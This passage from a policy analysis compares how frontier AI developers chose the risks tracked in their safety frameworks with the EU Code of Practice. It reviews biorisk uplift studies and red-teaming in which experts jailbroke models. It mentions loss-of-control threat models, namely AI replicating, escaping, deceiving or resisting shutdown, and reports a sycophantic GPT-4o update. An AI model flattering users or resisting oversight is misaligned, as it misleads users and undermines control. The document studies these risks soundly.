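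Google DeepMind derived one threshold by considering how amateurs might carry out an attack with a known biological agent. Many such agents are currently out of reach for non-experts, who don't know how much harm the agents could do or how to acquire and misuse them. A model could remove this obstacle by suggesting plausible attack strategies or giving detailed instructions. The threshold is therefore the ability to significantly help a non-expert develop a known biological threat. Google DeepMind derived seven thresholds in all, including another for experts who might develop new biological threats.

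Reasoning backwards this way makes a threshold open to criticism. Someone who thinks amateurs lack laboratory skill more than knowledge can see which step to dispute and what would follow if they were right. The method has a similar limit to OpenAI's tripwires, because researchers won't set a threshold for a path they overlook.

However, the method starts only after someone has chosen a domain. Google DeepMind's only stated reason for choosing these four domains was that its initial research suggested future models were most likely to pose severe risks in them. "Most likely" implies a comparison with other domains, but Dragan and colleagues mention investigating only four, and they included all four.

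Some domains were also narrower than their names suggest. Google DeepMind included biological threats but not chemical, radiological and nuclear ones, which it already covered in other evaluations and might add later. An outside commentary, *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, defends starting with biological threats because they scale up more dangerously and are probably easier for an AI to assist. Google DeepMind's autonomy domain covered people misusing autonomous models, and left systems that act against humans of their own accord to a future version of the framework.

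It expected to add domains as its research continued and promised periodic reviews, but it did not say what evidence would be enough to add a domain.

### Naver and Magic

Naver (2024) took its two risks from the potential harms "that many people voice concern over". One is loss of control, which Naver defined as AI systems causing severe disempowerment of the human species. The other is misuse, with biochemical weapons as the example. No other early framework started from public concern, which is a weak basis for a threat model because people may worry about the wrong things.

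Naver's framework does not name cyber attacks as a risk, although they were one of the seven domains in a contest Naver held in April 2024, in which participants tried to provoke harmful outputs from language models. When new issues arise, Naver's Future AI Center discusses potential risks and a working group decides which ones to bring to the board. Naver published no criteria for that decision.

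In a passage quoted in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), Magic named "at least four threat models of concern": cyber offence, AI research, autonomous replication and, "potentially", help with biological weapons. The order suits a company that builds coding models, since these would probably be more useful to a hacker than to a biologist, but Magic does not give this reason in the quoted passage. It promised to develop detailed evaluations for these threat models, with expert input, before it deployed frontier coding models.

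### The domains side by side

Three of the four risks that the Code specifies have at least a partial counterpart in most of the early frameworks. The frameworks cover harmful manipulation much less, so the table omits it.

| Framework | CBRN | Cyber offence | Loss of control, or nearest equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Yes, starting with biological weapons | Partial: an example of misuse, with threat models still to come | Close: autonomy and replication, including action against designers' intent |
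| OpenAI, 2023 | Yes | Yes | Close: model autonomy, including replication, escape and AI research |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Partial: biological only | Yes | Partial: autonomy and AI research, mainly as misuse |
| Naver, 2024 | Partial: biochemical weapons, as an example | Not named, though "misuse" could include it | Yes, but only as the disempowerment of humanity |
| Magic, 2024 | Partial: "potentially" biological | Yes | Partial: autonomous replication and AI research |
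| Anthropic, 2024 | Yes | Partial: under assessment, with no threshold | Partial: AI research, with replication deferred |

The last column needs the most caution. The definition in METR's example framework includes self-replication and the automation of AI research among the ways people might lose control of a model, alongside deception and resistance to having its goals changed, but these capabilities are not the same thing as losing control. A model could automate a laboratory's research while doing everything its developers asked, and another could resist being shut down without being good at research. A developer that tests only for research ability would therefore miss some routes to loss of control.

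### Wide lists and short lists

The five developers published only their final short lists of risk domains, sometimes with a few candidates for later. None of them first published a wide list of possible harms and then narrowed it.

There are hints that some developers did more in private. OpenAI looked for tripwires that different scenarios had in common, so it must have had a set of scenarios in mind. Anthropic wrote in 2024 of its decision to "prioritize" certain capabilities, which suggests that it had compared them with others. But the published record is also consistent with either company having started from commonly discussed risks and checked that nothing obvious was missing.

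METR's December 2025 review of twelve companies' policies found that the most common threat models were biological weapons, cyber attacks and automated AI research. This agreement would be good evidence that these are the most important dangers if the companies had chosen them independently.

The developers did not work independently. The Alignment Research Center, the parent of ARC Evals, tested for OpenAI whether GPT-4 could replicate itself, and ARC Evals later advised Anthropic on its own replication tests. Anthropic discussed its 2024 priorities with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. OpenAI cited policies like Anthropic's as a contribution that others should copy. Sharing expertise is good, but it also means one oversight can end up in every framework. The frameworks' agreement is therefore some evidence that the chosen domains are serious, but it is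 hardly any evidence that the excluded domains are not.

### The case for a short list, and the objection to it

The developers had sensible reasons to track only a few risks. OpenAI wanted to "go deep" in each category so that it would test for the worst case. This takes specialists, modified versions of a model and months of work, which a company cannot repeat for dozens of kinds of harm. Anthropic argued that safeguards should be proportional to risk, so that the strictest ones apply to the most dangerous models and do not hold up useful work on others.

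Developers also had reason to keep the list of risk domains short, because crossing a threshold could require them to delay a release or stop training. A company has some hope of keeping a promise to do this if its model could help with biological weapons. If every form of bias or misinformation could halt a model, the company would soon ignore or weaken the promise. Developers also had usage policies and other research teams for less extreme harms.

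Developers mostly did not explain why they excluded risk domains from their early frameworks. A reader usually cannot tell whether a developer studied a missing domain and found little danger, postponed it, or never thought of it. Anthropic states in a footnote that it left out indirect societal harm, but does not give its reasons. Google DeepMind's framework does not say whether anyone considered a fifth domain besides those it planned to add.

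The objection is less fair where developers gave reasons. Anthropic explained in 2024 why cyber operations had no threshold, and Google DeepMind listed misaligned AI as future work. But both developers meant to return to these subjects, and explanations for leaving a risk out altogether are much rarer.

Both sides can be right, because they are talking about different stages. Limited resources justify testing only a short list of risks in depth, but not withholding the longer list, if there was one, since giving a sentence of reasoning for each rejected candidate would have taken only a few pages. Secrecy is also a weak reason for withholding it. A detailed attack scenario can help an attacker, but a statement such as "we considered attacks on the power grid and left them out because our models add little" would not.

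### OpenAI's criteria of April 2025

OpenAI partly met the objection when it revised its framework, after the period of the early frameworks but before the final Code. The revised *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a risk to meet all five of its criteria before OpenAI tracks it. OpenAI credited Meta's framework, published earlier that year, as part of the inspiration. Most of the criteria have some counterpart in the Code.

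| Criterion | What it requires | Nearest test in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path to severe harm that frontier AI makes possible | The risk could stem from the model |
| Measurable | Evaluations that closely track the potential for the harm | None when identifying risks |
| Severe | A plausible threat model with thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Significant impact on the Union market |
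| Net new | An outcome that existing tools (as of 2021, for example) could not produce at that scale, at that cost or for that actor | Specificity to high-impact capabilities |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel immediately, or that nobody can feasibly remedy | Speed and irreversibility, as contributing characteristics |

A risk that fails a criterion but could still contribute to severe harm can become a "research category". OpenAI then develops the threat model and better ways to measure the ability, and may start tracking the risk later.

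Under these criteria, OpenAI kept only one of the four original categories, cybersecurity, in full. It made the nuclear and radiological half of CBRN a research category. It split model autonomy and tracked only self-improvement, the ability of AI to speed up AI research. Autonomous replication became a research category because its threat model was not yet mature enough. OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework. Either it had chosen the 2023 list by other criteria, or it changed its mind about most of the list within sixteen months.

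Publishing the criteria lets outsiders dispute the results. OpenAI, for example, explained that it did not track nuclear risk because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting, and because building a bomb would require fissile material and specialised equipment. A critic could accept the point about secrecy and still think that a risk this severe should be tracked.

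The example also shows why "measurable" is a weak criterion. How well a company can test for a danger has no bearing on how bad it is, so a company that tracks only what it can measure may get very good at measuring the wrong things. The research categories reduce this problem, but most of them have milder and vaguer consequences than a tracked category. Under the Code, by contrast, a signatory must identify a systemic risk even if it cannot measure it, because measurement matters only later, when the signatory sets its acceptance criteria.

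The last criterion is also stricter than its counterpart in the Code. Under the Code, speed and irreversibility can support a finding that a risk is systemic, but a signatory cannot dismiss a risk merely because it builds slowly and its harm is reversible. OpenAI's criteria exclude such risks from the tracked list. A provider that applied its 2025 criteria unchanged under the Code would therefore probably miss some systemic risks, especially gradual ones.

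## What did the early frameworks leave out?

Of the four risks the Code specifies, harmful manipulation had the weakest precedent, because only one early developer tracked anything like it. The Code's open list adds harms that the early frameworks barely covered, such as discrimination and the concentration of power. Developers knew about most of these harms and worked on many of them, but outside their frameworks, where they had made no commitment to hold back a model based on test results.

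### Persuasion before the Code

OpenAI was the only early developer to track persuasion. In its 2023 framework, it graded models on their ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour. The highest grade was for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI promised to release only models that scored "medium" or below after safeguards, so a "high" score for persuasion alone would have blocked a release.

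OpenAI did use the persuasion category in its August 2024 system card for GPT-4o. A system card describes how a developer tested a model and what problems it found. OpenAI rated GPT-4o low for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. The model came closest to the limit in persuasion, where its written arguments just reached medium. They were not more persuasive overall than arguments written by professionals, though they did better in three of twelve comparisons.

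None of the other early frameworks had a threshold for persuasion. Anthropic had considered it and set it aside, while Google DeepMind, Naver and Magic did not name it as a risk domain. Google DeepMind's researchers nevertheless tested Gemini models for persuasion and deception in March 2024, two months before the company published its framework, and in April Anthropic published an experiment on how persuasive its models' arguments were. Neither company said what result would make a model too dangerous to release.

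### Why OpenAI dropped persuasion

OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025. It said that the framework covers only severe harm and that persuasion risks do not fit its criteria. It also said that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cited its work on an industry standard for tracing the origin of digital content and its support for state bills on the same subject in Florida and California.

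OpenAI continued to work on persuasion. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigned the subject to the company's Model Spec (its rules for how models should behave), its restrictions on using its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse.

The first reason is hard to assess, because OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria persuasion failed. Its threshold for severe harm had barely changed since 2023, when it considered persuasion serious enough to track, so the new requirement that harm be instantaneous or irremediable is a more likely explanation. Propaganda usually works slowly, and people can sometimes undo its effects. But OpenAI also declined to make persuasion a "research category", which requires only that an ability could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI therefore seems to have decided either that persuasion could not contribute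 to severe harm, or that other teams were better placed to handle it.

The second reason is stronger. If a government uses a model to run thousands of fake accounts before an election, each post may be no more persuasive than one a person could write. The danger comes from the number of posts and the way the accounts work together. A test of the model before release would miss most of this danger, while an investigator who can see many accounts might catch it. The argument is weaker when a model persuades one person over a long conversation, because the danger then depends much more on the model's own ability, which a developer can test before release.

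### Manipulation becomes a specified risk

OpenAI dropped persuasion in April 2025, but the Code's drafters kept manipulation among the systemic risks. Their first draft, in November 2024, included persuasion and manipulation. The third draft, in March 2025, kept harmful manipulation on the compulsory list, and the final Code made it one of the four specified risks.

Samwald and colleagues do not explain at length why they chose it, but most of the reasons are in their definition. It covers persuasion, deception and personalised targeting, particularly over several exchanges and where people cannot reasonably detect the influence. The harm they have in mind is damage to democratic processes and fundamental rights. The Act protects against such harm even when nobody dies, so OpenAI's measure of severity would miss much of it. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous persuasive models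 are and partly about which kinds of harm to count.

Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation on 22 September 2025, about ten weeks after the Commission published the Code. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) says a model reaches the threshold if someone could misuse it to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in certain high-stakes contexts, and severe harm could reasonably result. It attributes the threshold to the company's own research into how generative AI manipulates people, and does not mention the Code. That research did predate the Code, but Google had signed the Code, which required it to treat manipulation as a systemic risk anyway, so the law probably influenced the timing.

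Google DeepMind's approach to measurement is further along than its threshold. A representative told the reporter for Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) that the company had developed new evaluations, which included human participants. Google DeepMind (2026) described the design of such a study the following March:

1. Researchers recruit participants and record their attitudes on a subject.
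2. They assign each participant at random to a comparison group without AI, or to a conversation with a model that has or has not received explicit steering.
3. They measure the participants' attitudes again, see how they behave, and then debrief them.

The study measured efficacy (how well the manipulation works) and propensity (how readily a model manipulates). A design like this can show that a model changes minds more than the comparison material does, but it cannot by itself show how large a shift would cause harm on a severe scale, because that depends on who uses the model, on whom and for how long.

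Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) acknowledges this uncertainty, labeling the threshold "exploratory" and saying it may change substantially. It recommends no more than a moderate level of security for a model that reaches the threshold, on the grounds that the harm would develop relatively slowly and society has ways to defend itself against large-scale misuse. OpenAI may have had similar reasons for excluding persuasion altogether. Google DeepMind's response seems better, because the slowness of a harm affects how much protection is needed but is a poor reason not to watch for it.

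### OpenAI's two frameworks

Manipulation returned to OpenAI's published risk categories in 2026, in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. This document summarises the framework OpenAI maintains under the Code, covers the Code's four specified risks, and also serves as the company's framework under a Californian law on frontier AI. OpenAI had earlier removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework, but when it published the new document it said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI therefore recognises manipulation as a systemic risk for legal purposes but has not restored it to the framework it designed for itself.

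OpenAI's treatment of manipulation is also thin. The company estimates the probability and severity of harm for CBRN, cyber offence and loss of control, but is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. The document sets out three risk tiers for each of those three risks and none for manipulation. It repeats the April 2025 argument that measures such as monitoring after release may work better than testing the model beforehand.

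This is difficult to reconcile with the Code, which requires an estimate of probability and severity for every identified risk and measurable tiers for the four specified risks. Monitoring does not replace testing either, because the AI Office has described data on real-world use as a possible complement to testing, according to CADE. OpenAI may have given the AI Office a fuller version than the one it published. If it did not, it has identified the risk but not yet done the work that should follow.

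Still, the company has had to explain publicly why it cannot yet assess manipulation, whereas in April 2025 it could remove the subject with one paragraph and did not have to give anyone a method for measuring it.

### Where developers handled rights and societal harms

The other, wider gap covers risks listed in Appendix 1.1 of the Code, including risks to non-discrimination, privacy, public mental health, democratic processes and economic security, and risks from concentration of power. No early framework gave any of these its own domain, although persuasion overlapped with the risk to democratic processes. OpenAI's system cards show that the company was nonetheless working on most of them.

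| Risk in Appendix 1.1 | GPT-4 system card, March 2023 | GPT-4o system card, August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Stereotypes and unequal quality of service | Unequal performance for different voices and accents |
| Privacy | Identifying people by combining personal data | Identifying speakers from their voices |
| Public mental health | Advice or encouragement to self-harm | Emotional reliance on the model |
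| Democratic processes | Disinformation and influence operations | Persuasion, with a score |
| Concentration of power | No section of its own | No section of its own |

OpenAI asked more than 50 outside experts to try to provoke harmful behaviour from GPT-4, a practice known as red-teaming. It then trained the model to refuse many of the requests that had worked. Where training was not enough, OpenAI relied on its usage policies. Among other things, these prohibited customers from using its models for high-risk government decisions in areas such as criminal justice and asylum, where a biased answer could be especially damaging.

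Work on these harms continued between releases. In October 2024, OpenAI published a study of whether ChatGPT answered people differently depending on what their names suggested about their sex or race. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both leave other risks to wider company practices outside their frameworks. The short lists in the early frameworks therefore don't mean that developers ignored everything else.

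Only some of the risks in the GPT-4o card had a preset limit that would block release. OpenAI scored the model's persuasiveness on a fixed scale, and a score one grade higher would have kept the model from release. OpenAI also reported that some early users spoke to the model as if they had formed a bond with it, and that one told it this was their last day together. The company said it would study emotional reliance further, but it had no scale for this risk and had not said in advance how much reliance would be too much. No finding about reliance could therefore have committed OpenAI to delaying the model, though it could still have chosen to do so.

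That judgement failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o noticeably more sycophantic. It withdrew the update within days. The company later explained that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but that it had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because the other results looked good. It then promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch. The company would have found it harder to overrule the testers if it had already agreed that their concern could stop a release. A threshold might not have caught the problem, because somebody would first have had to think of measuring sycophancy.

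Another weakness of usage policies is that they bind customers, so they are poorly suited to harms that come from the developer, such as a privacy breach during training or a discriminatory tendency in the model itself. Concentration of power is the extreme case, because the organisation that gains too much power might be the one that wrote the policy.

### The dispute over what "systemic" means

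The Code's drafters had to decide whether providers should assess harms such as discrimination alongside bioweapons and loss of control. Their first draft listed six systemic risks, including large-scale discrimination. According to Torchio and Goodger (2025), in *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU*, a brief for the European Policy Centre, a Brussels think tank, the second draft divided the list into systemic risks and additional risks for consideration. Discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights were in the second group, which was optional. The third draft weakened this group's title further, to types of risk "for potential consideration".

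Civil society groups objected strongly to the change. In *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), the digital rights organisation CDT pointed out that recital 110 of the Act mentions harmful bias, discrimination and harm to privacy when describing systemic risk. CDT attributed the change to a narrow reading of the law, under which a risk is systemic only if high-impact capabilities cause it.

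The legal argument is good but not conclusive, because a recital helps to interpret a law but does not create duties. The binding definition covers fundamental rights, but its specificity test requires some link to high-impact capabilities. Still, the legislators are unlikely to have mentioned discrimination in the recital if they thought it could never meet that test. The most natural reading is that only some harms to rights are systemic. A list of purely optional risks therefore looks too weak, but this does not make every risk to rights compulsory.

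A joint letter from civil society organisations, published by CDT (2025), made the more practical objection that a Code mentioning fundamental rights only for information would be a poor model for the technical standards that will eventually replace it. The signatories also accused the drafters of departing from an international consensus, because the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI covers risks to fundamental rights. Members of the European Parliament had expressed "great concern" in the same month.

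The case for concentrating on extreme harms was partly legal. Torchio and Goodger report that some experts thought the Code stretched the principles of the Act, and that industry opposed strict rules on risk. They also acknowledge that defining risk too broadly could burden developers and delay even low-risk models. The EU already has laws on discrimination and privacy, and these harms depend largely on how an employer or a bank uses a model, which the developer may not know. But the developer is best placed to find out whether a new model can help build a weapon. If a company has a limited number of skilled testers, there is a case for using them where no other safeguard exists.

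*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* argues that systemic risk does not come only from the most extreme abilities, and that the Act focuses too narrowly on the capabilities of single models. It draws on finance, where a risk is systemic if failures spread and threaten the system as a whole. If hundreds of firms use the same language model to screen job applicants, assess loans and moderate posts, and the model is biased against a group, members of that group may face the same bias at every firm they deal with. Each decision does a small harm, but the harms are correlated, and together they cause serious damage. A model of ordinary capability can cause this damage if it is widely used.

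This account of systemic risk is good, and arguably better than the Act's, but the Code's drafters could not adopt it in full because a code of practice cannot change the definition in the law. The Act is consistent with half of the argument, since it requires that a risk can spread along the value chain, but it conflicts with the other half by requiring a link to high-impact capabilities. Most of the dispute over the Code comes from the combination of these two requirements.

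The Commission has avoided taking sides. In a press release quoted by ASIS, an association of security professionals, it gave "risks to fundamental rights and safety" as examples of systemic risks, then illustrated them with chemical and biological weapons and loss of control.

### Four compulsory risks and an open list

The final Code made four risks compulsory and moved the rest to an open list that signatories must draw on when they look for risks. There are therefore still two classes of risk at the identification stage, and discrimination is in the second, where its inclusion depends on the signatory's own analysis. Torchio and Goodger welcome the end of the hierarchy because the final version "does not distinguish between systemic risks", but that is true only after a provider has identified a risk.

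Rights advocates also recommend adding discrimination to Appendix 1, which already includes it. Samwald and colleagues name non-discrimination among the examples in Appendix 1.1 and discriminatory bias among the sources of risk. But advocates have no guarantee that a signatory will assess discrimination in depth.

Critics can therefore say that the Code weakens its own requirement. It asks providers to consider many societal harms but lets them discard any that are not specific to high-impact capabilities, and weaker models can also cause most of these harms. Defenders can reply that a provider cannot discard them quietly, because it must describe its identification process to the AI Office and produce its records of key decisions on request.

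The public evidence so far supports the critics. Google DeepMind says it considers a wide range of risks, using its internal lists, its own expertise and outside research. It settled on four domains: CBRN, cyber, harmful manipulation, and a combination of machine learning research and misalignment. These closely match the Code's four specified risks. OpenAI also describes a broad assessment and identifies exactly those four specified risks. Neither document names a risk that the company considered and rejected, or gives a reason for rejecting one.

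Two companies are a small sample, and both documents are written for the public, so they may omit work that a Model Report would include. For example, Google might have spent months on discrimination and found that its newest model added nothing to the risk. The companies may also treat some harms from the open list under the four specified risks. OpenAI's description of harmful manipulation includes election interference and influence operations, which covers a large part of the risk to democratic processes. Discrimination, privacy and concentration of power are not covered in this way, and the open list appears to have had little effect on how the two published frameworks treat them.

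The reply is more convincing for careless providers than for those determined to leave risks out. If a signatory never considered privacy, the AI Office could see the gap in its account of the process. The Office also receives reports from all signatories, so it can ask why one company identified a risk that another, with a similar model, did not. That comparison does not help if every company identifies the same few risks.

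If the Office asks why a provider left out discrimination and finds no recorded reason, it has a fairly simple complaint about process. A weak reason is harder to challenge. The provider could argue that older and smaller models discriminate too, and whether that justifies the omission depends on the meaning of "specific", which is unsettled.

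## What outside evidence supported the early threat models?

A developer can use outside evidence to choose which risks to track, or to find out whether a particular model makes a chosen risk worse. A history of terrorist attacks helps mainly with the choice, while an experiment in which volunteers plan an attack with a model's help mainly tests the model. Most of the detailed evidence available before 2025 came from tests, and the best-known tests concerned biological weapons. These tests could show how much a model helped a would-be attacker, but not whether biological weapons deserved more attention than attacks on power grids or financial markets.

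### Anthropic's work with biosecurity experts

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) describes a six-month project in which the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity experts probing its model for harmful biological information. Anthropic published the post on 26 July 2023, two months before its first Responsible Scaling Policy, so it had the findings when it wrote the policy.

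The experts first worked with Anthropic on a threat model that set out which information is dangerous, how an attacker would combine it, and how accurate and frequent a model's answers would have to be. They gave little weight to a single alarming answer, because an attacker often needs many correct pieces in sequence. The experts then learned to "jailbreak" the model, or get around its safeguards, through a secure interface without the monitoring Anthropic used on its public products.

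They found that the model sometimes gave accurate, detailed, expert-level answers. This was rare in most of the areas they studied but more common in others, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker who otherwise had only the internet, and could make some tasks possible for the first time. The company thought both effects were probably small but growing fast, and that the danger might become real within two to three years.

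Outsiders could not check Anthropic's findings because it considered the details too sensitive to publish and reported no scores or comparison group. It listed a comparison between a model and a search engine among the experiments it still wanted to run. The most important claim, that a model provides help beyond what is available on the internet, therefore rested on expert judgement.

The project shaped Anthropic's threat models within biology but doesn't explain why Anthropic started there. The company called biology a "test project" for a method it hoped to use in many fields. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) later gave fuller reasons: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis, standard kits and easily available equipment have removed some of the material obstacles to an attack. These are good reasons to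 choose biology over other fields, but readers of the 2023 policy did not have them.

### The two studies of January 2024

In January 2024, RAND, an American research institute, and OpenAI each published the kind of comparison Anthropic had called for.

In RAND's study *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), teams of three researchers played attackers. Each team had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to plan a biological attack in one of four fictional situations. For each situation, one team had only the internet, and two teams also had a language model. The study used two unnamed models, both from the summer of 2023. Eight experts in biology and security scored the 12 plans on a nine-point scale.

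Plans written with a model scored 3.30 on average, and plans written without one scored 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.64). No plan was good enough for an effective attack.

Twelve plans are too few to rule out a moderate effect. The published statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models could have made plans somewhat better or worse. Even with the largest improvement in that range, the average plan would still have had multiple flaws.

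A team's make-up seemed to matter more than its access to a model. RAND added three teams to one of the scenarios. Two knew little about biology or language models, and their plans came last and third from last. The third was skilled at jailbreaking and wrote the best plan of all, but Mouton and colleagues attribute its success in biology to careful reading of the scientific literature. Its score of 5.24 may be too high, because only four experts scored the plan and they skipped the formal discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

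The study measured the models' safeguards as well as their abilities. One of the two models refused so many detailed questions that its users went back to searching the web. An attacker with a jailbroken or stolen model might have got more help.

Walsh (2024) objected in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that RAND had tested only planning, so it may have overstated its results when it concluded that language models do not increase the risk of a biological attack. The objection is fair, because a model that does not improve a plan might still help someone whose experiment keeps failing.

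OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a larger trial with 100 participants. Fifty were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. Everyone could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly gave half of each group access to GPT-4 as well. The experts used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one. All participants answered five questions that together covered making and releasing a biological weapon, and specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used the model.

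On a ten-point scale, GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students. It raised completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. GPT-4 did not save time or lead to more original answers.

None of these differences was statistically significant after OpenAI corrected for the number of comparisons. This guards against false alarms, because anyone who makes dozens of comparisons will find a few large differences by luck. OpenAI noted in a footnote that the difference in accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at total accuracy. It also argued that the usual tests are badly suited to this purpose, because missing a real danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. That seems right, especially since the trial was too small to detect any but very large effects. The lack of significance therefore leaves open whether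 there was a real effect, and the experts' results give some reason to suspect one.

OpenAI also did not know how large an increase would be dangerous, and a bigger trial would not have solved that problem. It had built the trial as a "tripwire" for a risk it already tracked, but had not decided how large an increase should trigger it.

OpenAI was also surprised by how easily participants found dangerous instructions online without a model. Bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, so OpenAI inferred that the main obstacles are probably access to a laboratory and the skill to work in one. If so, a developer choosing which risks to assess should worry less about whether its model provides instructions and more about whether it can guide someone through laboratory work or operate a laboratory remotely.

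### Tests by governments

The UK and US governments had each set up an AI safety institute to test advanced models. The two institutes published the results of their joint test of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024, and of OpenAI's o1 in December. They tested both models' abilities in biology, cyber operations and software development, and compared the results with those of earlier models.

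These tests came too late to influence the early frameworks, the last of which appeared in October 2024. They also covered risks that developers had already chosen to track. Governments could help more with that choice. Anthropic acknowledges that governments know things about the plans and intentions of hostile groups that a company doesn't. Nobody has said publicly that such knowledge influenced any developer's list of risks before 2025.

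Another government project began to examine whether AI could help with laboratory work as well as planning. *AI Could Pose Pandemic-Scale Biosecurity Risks* (Pannu, Gebauer and colleagues, 2024) reports that researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory started assessing in July 2024 how well GPT-4o could help people with standard tasks such as keeping cells alive.

### What later studies found

The 2023 and 2024 studies tested models that are now several generations old. Later results depend heavily on whether participants worked on a computer or in a laboratory.

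Models quickly became more helpful with planning. Anthropic's *Strategic warning for AI risk* reports a small study in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, gave novices some help, though even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A few months later, participants using the Claude 4 models scored much higher and made far fewer critical errors than those with only the internet. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 would meaningfully help people with a basic scientific background, and applied its level 3 safeguards as a precaution.

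*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found an even clearer effect across eight sets of computer-based problems. Novices who could use several models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had no model on three of the four sets where a comparison was possible. Nearly 90% said they had little trouble getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. The study had only 57 participants, who knew whether they had access to a model, but neither fact easily explains an effect this large.

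The effect was much weaker in laboratory work. Anthropic found no benefit from Claude in its first laboratory trial, which had eight participants, in 2024. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a far larger trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, gave them access to a laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, and set them tasks that together model the construction of a virus from its genetic sequence. Half could use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, while the others had only the internet.

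Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). More of the model users succeeded at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%), but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues pooled the results for all the tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so models could have hindered people slightly or helped them considerably.

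The records of what participants did suggest why the benefit was small. Models gave usable instructions for growing cells but often supplied the wrong DNA sequences and materials for a harder task. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource. Still, model users got further through the steps of most tasks, even when they failed to finish.

These studies support part of the early threat models. Google DeepMind had assumed that amateurs were held back by not knowing how to acquire and misuse a dangerous agent, and models can now supply much of that knowledge. But amateurs need more than knowledge, and the laboratory trial weakens the case for treating a high score on a biology test as proof that a novice could build a weapon. The trial used models from mid-2025, and its participants were still learning to use them, so it does not show that today's models are harmless.

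Anthropic's 2023 forecast did reasonably well by its own standard. Less than two years later, the company decided it could no longer rule out meaningful help to novices. But Anthropic made both the forecast and the later judgement, and the laboratory trial had not shown that such help would be enough to produce a weapon.

### Evidence for choosing risks

OpenAI made the clearest attempt to use outside ideas to find risks it had missed. Its *Frontier risk and preparedness* describes a public contest that offered $25,000 in credits for each of the ten best accounts of how someone could misuse its models catastrophically. Hundreds of people entered, in half a dozen languages. OpenAI judged the entries on technical rigour, originality, clarity and the scale of possible damage. The winning ideas included causing a financial crisis, interfering with patients' medication and crashing planes by disrupting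 radio signals.

None of these became a category of its own in OpenAI's framework, although the company said the contest had revealed new types of risk and would improve its testing. The entries may have had little chance of changing the four categories, because OpenAI had announced them alongside the contest. About 70% of entrants emphasised persuasion, including radicalisation and political influence. This supported OpenAI's decision to track persuasion, but the contest page also listed persuasion first among the risks. The contest covered only misuse, so it was unlikely to identify accidents or slow, unintended harms.

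In its December 2023 framework, OpenAI also said its Preparedness team would study how dangerous abilities grow as models get larger and warn the company of changes ahead. A forecast could have the same consequences as a test result. If OpenAI expected a model to reach "high" risk in any category, it had to strengthen security before the model reached that level, and could not deploy the model until safeguards had reduced the risk. In one of the framework's examples, the team discovers a better way to prompt a model, projects "critical" cyber risk within six months and asks for an urgent decision.

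The Code has similar provisions. Signatories must estimate in their frameworks when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of their models has reached, and explain their assumptions. They must also act when they can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Both sets of forecasts concern risks that the company has already identified. A forecast of how good models will be at hacking gives a company time to improve security, but is unlikely to reveal a kind of harm that nobody has considered.

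OpenAI promised to monitor misuse for both purposes. The framework's sample scorecard would have recorded how many users employed a model for political persuasion and whether any election campaign relied on it. The company also hoped that misuse would reveal risks it was not yet tracking. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, a speaker from the company said that people will never think of some of these risks in advance, and that the company discovers them only when the public starts using a model. That is true of many harms, but waiting for public use to reveal them is a poor plan when the first case would already be a catastrophe.

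The framework's promise of outside audits was narrower. Independent auditors would reproduce OpenAI's evaluations or review their methods. They could find that the company had measured persuasion badly, but their task did not include judging whether it had chosen the right four categories. OpenAI's own Preparedness team was responsible for making the case for new ones.

### The eight methods in the Code

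Measure 3.1 of the Code lists eight methods for gathering model-independent information. Most had some precedent, but of very uneven strength.

| Method in Measure 3.1 | Precedent by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Web searches | Probably routine, but no developer described them as a method for finding risks |
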